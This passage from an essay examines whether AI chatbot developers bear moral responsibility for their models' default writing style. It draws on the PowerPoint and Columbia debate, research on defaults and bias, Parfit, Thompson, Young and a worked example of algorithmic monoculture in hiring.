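The remark appears in a single box, and none of the chapter's findings or recommendations mentions slides. They concern NASA's organisation, including its lack of an independent authority on technical requirements. Managers had refused the engineers' request for pictures of the wing and had cut a 40-minute briefing to a three-minute item at a later meeting, so a well-written report might have had no more effect than the slides did.

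### What the experiments found

Experiments give Tufte's charge some support. For *How the Design of Presentation Slides Affects Audience Comprehension*, Garner and Alley (2013) showed 110 engineering students an eight-minute presentation on how MRI scanners detect tumours. Everyone heard the same narration, but some saw slides that followed PowerPoint's defaults and others saw slides with a full-sentence heading and a picture or diagram as evidence. In essays written straight afterwards, the students who saw sentence headings scored 9.39 out of 15 on average, compared with 6.73 for those who saw the default slides. The sentence-heading group also misunderstood less and remembered more about a week later.

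The bullets may not have caused the difference. The default slides had twice as many words, and only 64 percent had a relevant picture, while every sentence-headed slide had one. On most of the sentence-headed slides, parts of the picture also appeared just as the narrator mentioned them. *Testing the Effect of Sentence Headlines in Teaching Slides* also favours sentence headlines, since students taught with them did significantly better on seven questions and worse on two. The paper goes too far in saying that PowerPoint's defaults "compel" people to write short headings, since anyone can type a sentence in the same space.

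Other evidence weakens the charge. Moulton, Türkay and Kosslyn (2017), in *Does a presentation's medium affect its message?*, randomly assigned people to present a business case with PowerPoint, with Prezi (a rival program) or without slides. Audiences rated the PowerPoint talks about as highly as those without slides, and understood and remembered the case equally well. The researchers also reviewed 28 comparisons of how well students learned from PowerPoint and from traditional teaching. Seventeen found no difference, nine favoured PowerPoint and two favoured traditional teaching. Most of these studies were poor, and none had randomly assigned presenters to a format.

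These results make it hard to believe that PowerPoint damages 80 percent of presentations. They don't contradict Garner and Alley, though, because Moulton and colleagues compared slides with no slides, while Garner and Alley compared two designs that anyone can make in PowerPoint. A default can be no worse than having no tool and still be worse than another default the maker could have chosen. The comparison with other possible defaults matters more for judging the maker.

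### The maker's part and the user's part

Tufte accepted that presenters are responsible for poor presentations, but thought some tools make poor work more likely. Robert Gaskins, who invented PowerPoint, put more of the responsibility on users. In *PowerPoint at 20*, Gaskins (2007) recalled that speakers were already reading out vague bullet points before the program existed. Tufte's own essay supports this by quoting the physicist Richard Feynman, who complained about the "little goddamn bullets" in NASA's briefings while investigating the Challenger accident of 1986, a year before PowerPoint went on sale. According to Brock, earlier slide programs had bulleted lists too.

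So PowerPoint's makers took a habit that offices already had and made it everyone's starting point. Sometimes they went further, as with the AutoContent Wizard, which specified where bullet points should go and supplied headings such as "Vision Statement", according to a press article reproduced on Tufte's page *The Columbia Evidence*. Gaskins conceded that later versions had made showy effects more tempting, but he opposed software that enforces a style, because its developers can't anticipate every use. Opera houses, for example, now use PowerPoint to project translated subtitles.

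Users contributed heavily to the Columbia slide's faults. Boeing's engineers wrote the misleading heading and put the crucial number last, and NASA's managers accepted slides when they could have asked for a report. The template didn't force the engineers to be brief either, since Boeing's slides had a median of 97 words, compared with 40 for a large sample of slides from the web.

Tufte also reports that lower-level NASA engineers exchanged several hundred emails about the danger, 90 percent of them in ordinary paragraphs. Different people may have written the emails and the slides, but the emails still suggest that a default can dominate one kind of document without spreading to people's other writing. Similarly, students who had used AI for one essay showed no sign of its style in the next.

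A chatbot's developer contributes more to the result than the maker of slide software, because PowerPoint leaves the user to write the text and a chatbot writes it for them. If a model had drafted the Boeing slide, the model would have written the reassuring heading. But a chatbot user can get a different layout by typing one sentence, which is easier than redesigning a template.

### Defaults as choices

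The case for holding developers responsible usually starts from the fact that some default has to exist. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) made the general argument in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* that people's preferences are often unclear, so the starting point will influence what they choose. A cafeteria manager has to put some food first in the line, and customers will take more of it. Since the manager can't avoid influencing them, Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the manager should choose an order that makes them better off, while leaving every option available.

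A critic in Cato Unbound, the libertarian Cato Institute's online magazine, replies that calling paternalism inevitable is itself a way of framing the debate, and that people tend to accept a frame without questioning it. This is a fair objection to part of the argument, because someone who has to set a default doesn't have to choose it for people's own good. The cafeteria manager could put the food in alphabetical order. A chatbot's developer could ask new users which of three sample answers they prefer, though the developer would still have to write the samples and choose a style for those who skip the question.

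If a developer could easily have chosen a different default, it owes people a reason for its choice beyond the fact that there had to be some default.

A design can also favour some people over others. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) argued that we can judge machines by the power and authority they embody as well as by their efficiency. He wrote that in some cases a design becomes "a way of settling an issue in a particular community". One of his examples is the mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. Breeders produced harder, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the machine. Only large farms could afford it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600 in roughly a decade. Winner didn't think anyone had plotted to push the other growers out.

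Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied a similar idea to software in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. The bias can come from attitudes that predate the system, from technical constraints, or from use in a setting the designers did not expect. All three could affect default style. Raters may share a prejudice about dialect, a reward model may treat length as a sign of quality, and a tone that one office finds friendly may seem rude in another country.

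Their definition requires unfairness as well as a difference in treatment. A preference for bullet points favors some tastes over others, so it is value-laden, but it is hard to call unjust. A model that gives condescending responses to people who write in Jamaican English easily meets the definition. Whether or not a style can be neutral, the case for a duty is much stronger when the default harms people than when it only disappoints them.

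### Effects too small to notice

No single leave request makes English less varied. The philosopher Derek Parfit dealt with this kind of problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody would notice the effect of that act alone.

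This argument applies to the person who sends the leave request, whose contribution is too small to notice. The developer's responsibility is easier to show because its one decision affects all the answers at once, which makes it more like a single torturer who controls all thousand buttons. If a new default adds two seconds to the time needed to read an answer, and a billion people each read one, they spend about 63 extra years reading in total.

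But adding up tiny burdens can mislead. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that it is wrong to leave a man in severe pain for an hour so that millions of people can watch a football match without interruption, however large their total enjoyment. By the same reasoning, two seconds each for a billion people may not give anyone a serious complaint. Parfit's victims do have one, because the small increases add up within each victim.

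The argument from scale therefore depends on whether small effects of style accumulate for particular people, as they sometimes do. A scientist who has always used the word "meticulous" may meet suspicion from one reader after another, and a speaker of a stigmatised dialect may get slightly worse answers every day. A general loss of variety is harder to classify because it harms nobody in particular but affects a language everyone shares. Later writers can't easily recover a way of writing that has fallen out of use.

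### Many hands

If a default does harm, it may be hard to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision that none of them seems responsible for it. Thompson asked what each person had contributed and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected simply blaming whoever was at the top or the whole organisation.

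Default style fits this description because raters, researchers, product managers and system prompt writers all contribute to it. According to OpenAI, dozens of people have written parts of its Model Spec, anyone at the company can propose changes, and a broad group from several departments approves the final text. This openness may improve the document, but it also makes it harder to identify who decided on a particular default, such as a cheerful tone.

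On Thompson's test, the people who designed the reward for the Nerdy personality had a good excuse at first, because they didn't know it would fill other answers with mentions of goblins. Anyone who noticed the effect and had the authority to remove the reward would not have that excuse. This suggests that a developer should make someone responsible for monitoring its default, so that such effects don't go unnoticed indefinitely.

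Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) examines harm that comes from many people acting within accepted rules. Its main examples are homelessness and clothing made in sweatshops. Looking for a culprit doesn't help much in such cases. Young argued that everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility to change it, and that how much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others.

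Developers have by far the most power over a default. Users gain from it, so they have some responsibility too. Universities and professional bodies can act together, for instance by accepting clear work in several styles. People whose dialect a model handles badly have the greatest interest in change, though Young wouldn't want them to bear all the responsibility for it. But her theory concerns serious injustice, so it applies better to dialect prejudice than to office memos that all look alike.

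### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

Each user may have a good reason to adopt a shared tool even when all of them would be better off without it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can happen, using a model in which firms can screen job applicants with their own staff or with an algorithm that other firms also use.

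In a small example, two firms each want to hire one of three applicants. One applicant is excellent and the other two are equally ordinary. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first, and each firm takes the highest applicant on its list who is still available. A firm's own staff rank the excellent applicant first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 20 percent. The algorithm is slightly more accurate, ranking her first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent.

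If both firms rely on their own staff, the firm that chooses first hires her half the time. When it misses her, it takes one of the ordinary applicants. The other firm then hires her if its staff put her first, or if they put her second and the applicant above her has gone, which happens half the time. The chance that either firm hires her is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.3 / 2) = 0.825

If both firms use the algorithm, they have the same list, so they hire her unless she is last on it:

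0.6 + 0.2 = 0.80

The table shows the chance that a particular firm hires her.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own staff | 41.25% | 38% |
| The algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40 percent chance instead of the 41.25 percent it could have had. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but when it makes one, no independent opinion is left to correct it.

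In the earlier model of writers who share a chatbot, conformity had a hidden downside because the writers liked to stand out. In this example, nobody cares about variety, and people lose only because their errors coincide.

The model fits the conference where AI reviews focused less on clarity than human reviews did. If all of a paper's reviewers relied on the same AI model, they could all overlook the same unclear argument. The model doesn't fit the leave request, where employees aren't competing for one excellent paragraph. In general, it gives more reason to worry about shared judgements and ideas than about shared layout.

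It also shows why the developer's position matters. Neither firm can solve the problem alone, since giving up the algorithm would reduce its chance from 40 to 38 percent. If the developer could give each firm a separate list with the same accuracy but independent errors, the chance that one of them hires her would rise to

0.6 + 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.2 / 2) = 0.88

That is better than the other two outcomes. Real models may not be able to do this, because a model asked twice often makes the same mistake twice.

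### Replies on the developers' behalf

One reply is that users choose freely, since nobody has to use a chatbot or keep its first draft, and OpenAI describes its defaults as "overridable starting points". This is a strong reply when only the user is affected. It is weaker the fewer users change their settings, and weaker still when the defaults harm other people. The manager who reads the leave note never agreed to its style, and neither firm in the hiring example can avoid the loss by choosing differently.

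Another objection is that employers and schools make norms, while a chatbot can't mark an essay or dismiss anyone. Alvero, Sedlacek and colleagues (2025), in *Digital accents, homogeneity-by-design, and the evolving social science of written language*, agree that publishers and schools have historically enforced standard writing, and add that these institutions filtered the text that models learn from. A chatbot's developer inherits an existing norm, as PowerPoint's makers did, but decides how widely to spread it. Several institutions can be responsible for the same norm, so showing that schools enforce it doesn't clear the developer.

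Defenders can also point out that people have always standardised languages, often with good results. In 1490 the printer William Caxton told a story about a merchant who asked a woman in Kent for "eggs". She replied that she spoke no French, because her word for them was "eyren". Caxton had to decide which word to print, and over the next few centuries the choices of printers, whom nobody had elected, helped make English easier to read across the country. A shared written form lets strangers trade and learn from one another, and chatbots now give more people access to it.

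These benefits come mostly from agreement on spelling, grammar and common words. Readers probably don't gain as much when wedding speeches or arguments also follow the same pattern. There were also many printers, and they spelled the same words differently for generations, so rival forms had time to compete. A company can change the default for hundreds of millions of people in a day. That speed leaves less time to notice a mistake, though it doesn't make the change itself bad.

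The hardest objection to answer is that a company that steers style for society's good takes on a power nobody gave it. OpenAI makes a similar point about ethics, saying it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. A developer that gave some employees a style they liked less, only to keep the office's notes varied, would be using them for a purpose they hadn't chosen. The same tension exists in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, under which the model should both help people on their own terms and avoid flattening the world's diversity.

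A developer that leaves the default alone still has this power, because the old default also influences people. But choosing a style because users will probably want it is different from choosing one to reform how a society writes. The wider the purpose, the more a developer needs authority beyond its own judgement. This objection therefore applies most to duties that require a developer to pursue a public goal, and hardly at all to duties that limit its power or expose it to criticism.

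### Duties from strongest to weakest

Developers' strongest duty is to disclose their defaults and the reasons for them. Disclosure takes little effort, and the argument that developers can't avoid choosing a default directly supports it. It also addresses the worry about unaccountable power, since outsiders can't challenge a choice they don't know about. Thaler and Sunstein similarly say in *Nudge* (2008) that nobody should adopt a nudge they would be unwilling to defend in public. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "transparency and accountability tool" and says that public feedback has led to many changes to it.

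A developer often doesn't know why its model has a habit, such as using "delve", but it could still publish measurements with each release, such as average answer length and the share of answers that contain lists. Disclosure may not do much to make answers more varied, though. In a 2015 experiment, George Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life care. Telling them beforehand that the form had a default that might influence them did little to weaken the default's effect.

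The duty to make the default easy to change is nearly as strong. It follows from the part of Sunstein and Thaler's position that protects freedom of choice, and it gives users more power without giving the company more. Gaskins's opera subtitles are also a good argument for it. But the settings won't affect convergence much unless they cover the drafts that people send to others, and even a good setting doesn't help the people who receive those drafts.

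Developers also have a weaker duty, which depends on scale, to test how a default affects variety. The arguments from small effects and shared errors both support this duty, because only the developer can compare two defaults before millions of people use one. The closest precedent is Friedman and Nissenbaum's proposal to judge software by its freedom from bias as well as its reliability and accuracy. They were concerned with unfairness, so testing for variety would extend their idea.

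Such a test needn't be expensive. A developer could collect rough notes by several hundred people, have the model turn them into emails under the old and new defaults, and measure how much the emails differ from each other and how often a reader or a program can match each one to its author. Current models differ on this kind of measure, which suggests that developers have room to improve. A developer could still keep a new default that did badly, since it might be much clearer, but would have to weigh the loss. A company with only a few thousand users could reasonably skip the test.

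How much a developer should consult the people affected depends on what is at stake. Few people would want a public consultation on emojis, but a developer should consult speakers of a dialect before its model replies to users in that dialect. Young's theory supports this because it gives the people with the greatest interest in a change a part in deciding it. Alvero and colleagues want scholars of language to advise developers, and the organisers of the public exercise behind Anthropic's collective constitution started from the view that developers shouldn't decide alone. People who receive model-written text, such as managers and teachers, should take part too, because the defaults affect them as well as users.

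The weakest claim is that developers must avoid convergence altogether. They couldn't do this, because employers, schools and users also shape how people write. Avoiding convergence would sometimes be harmful, since a shared form helps strangers understand one another, and it would require social steering that nobody has authorised. In *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, Schneier and Palmer (2026) come fairly close to asking developers to avoid it. They fear that people will adopt the speech patterns of models trained mostly on written and scripted language, and they call on developers to find ways to train models on informal conversation. They admit that they don't know the best solution, and that recording conversations on a large scale would raise serious privacy concerns.

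A narrower duty, to vary the default when several styles would serve the user and the reader equally well, is easier to defend. In those cases a developer has little reason to give everyone the same style. It could vary the opening of a leave request, for example, without making anyone's request worse or deciding how people ought to write.
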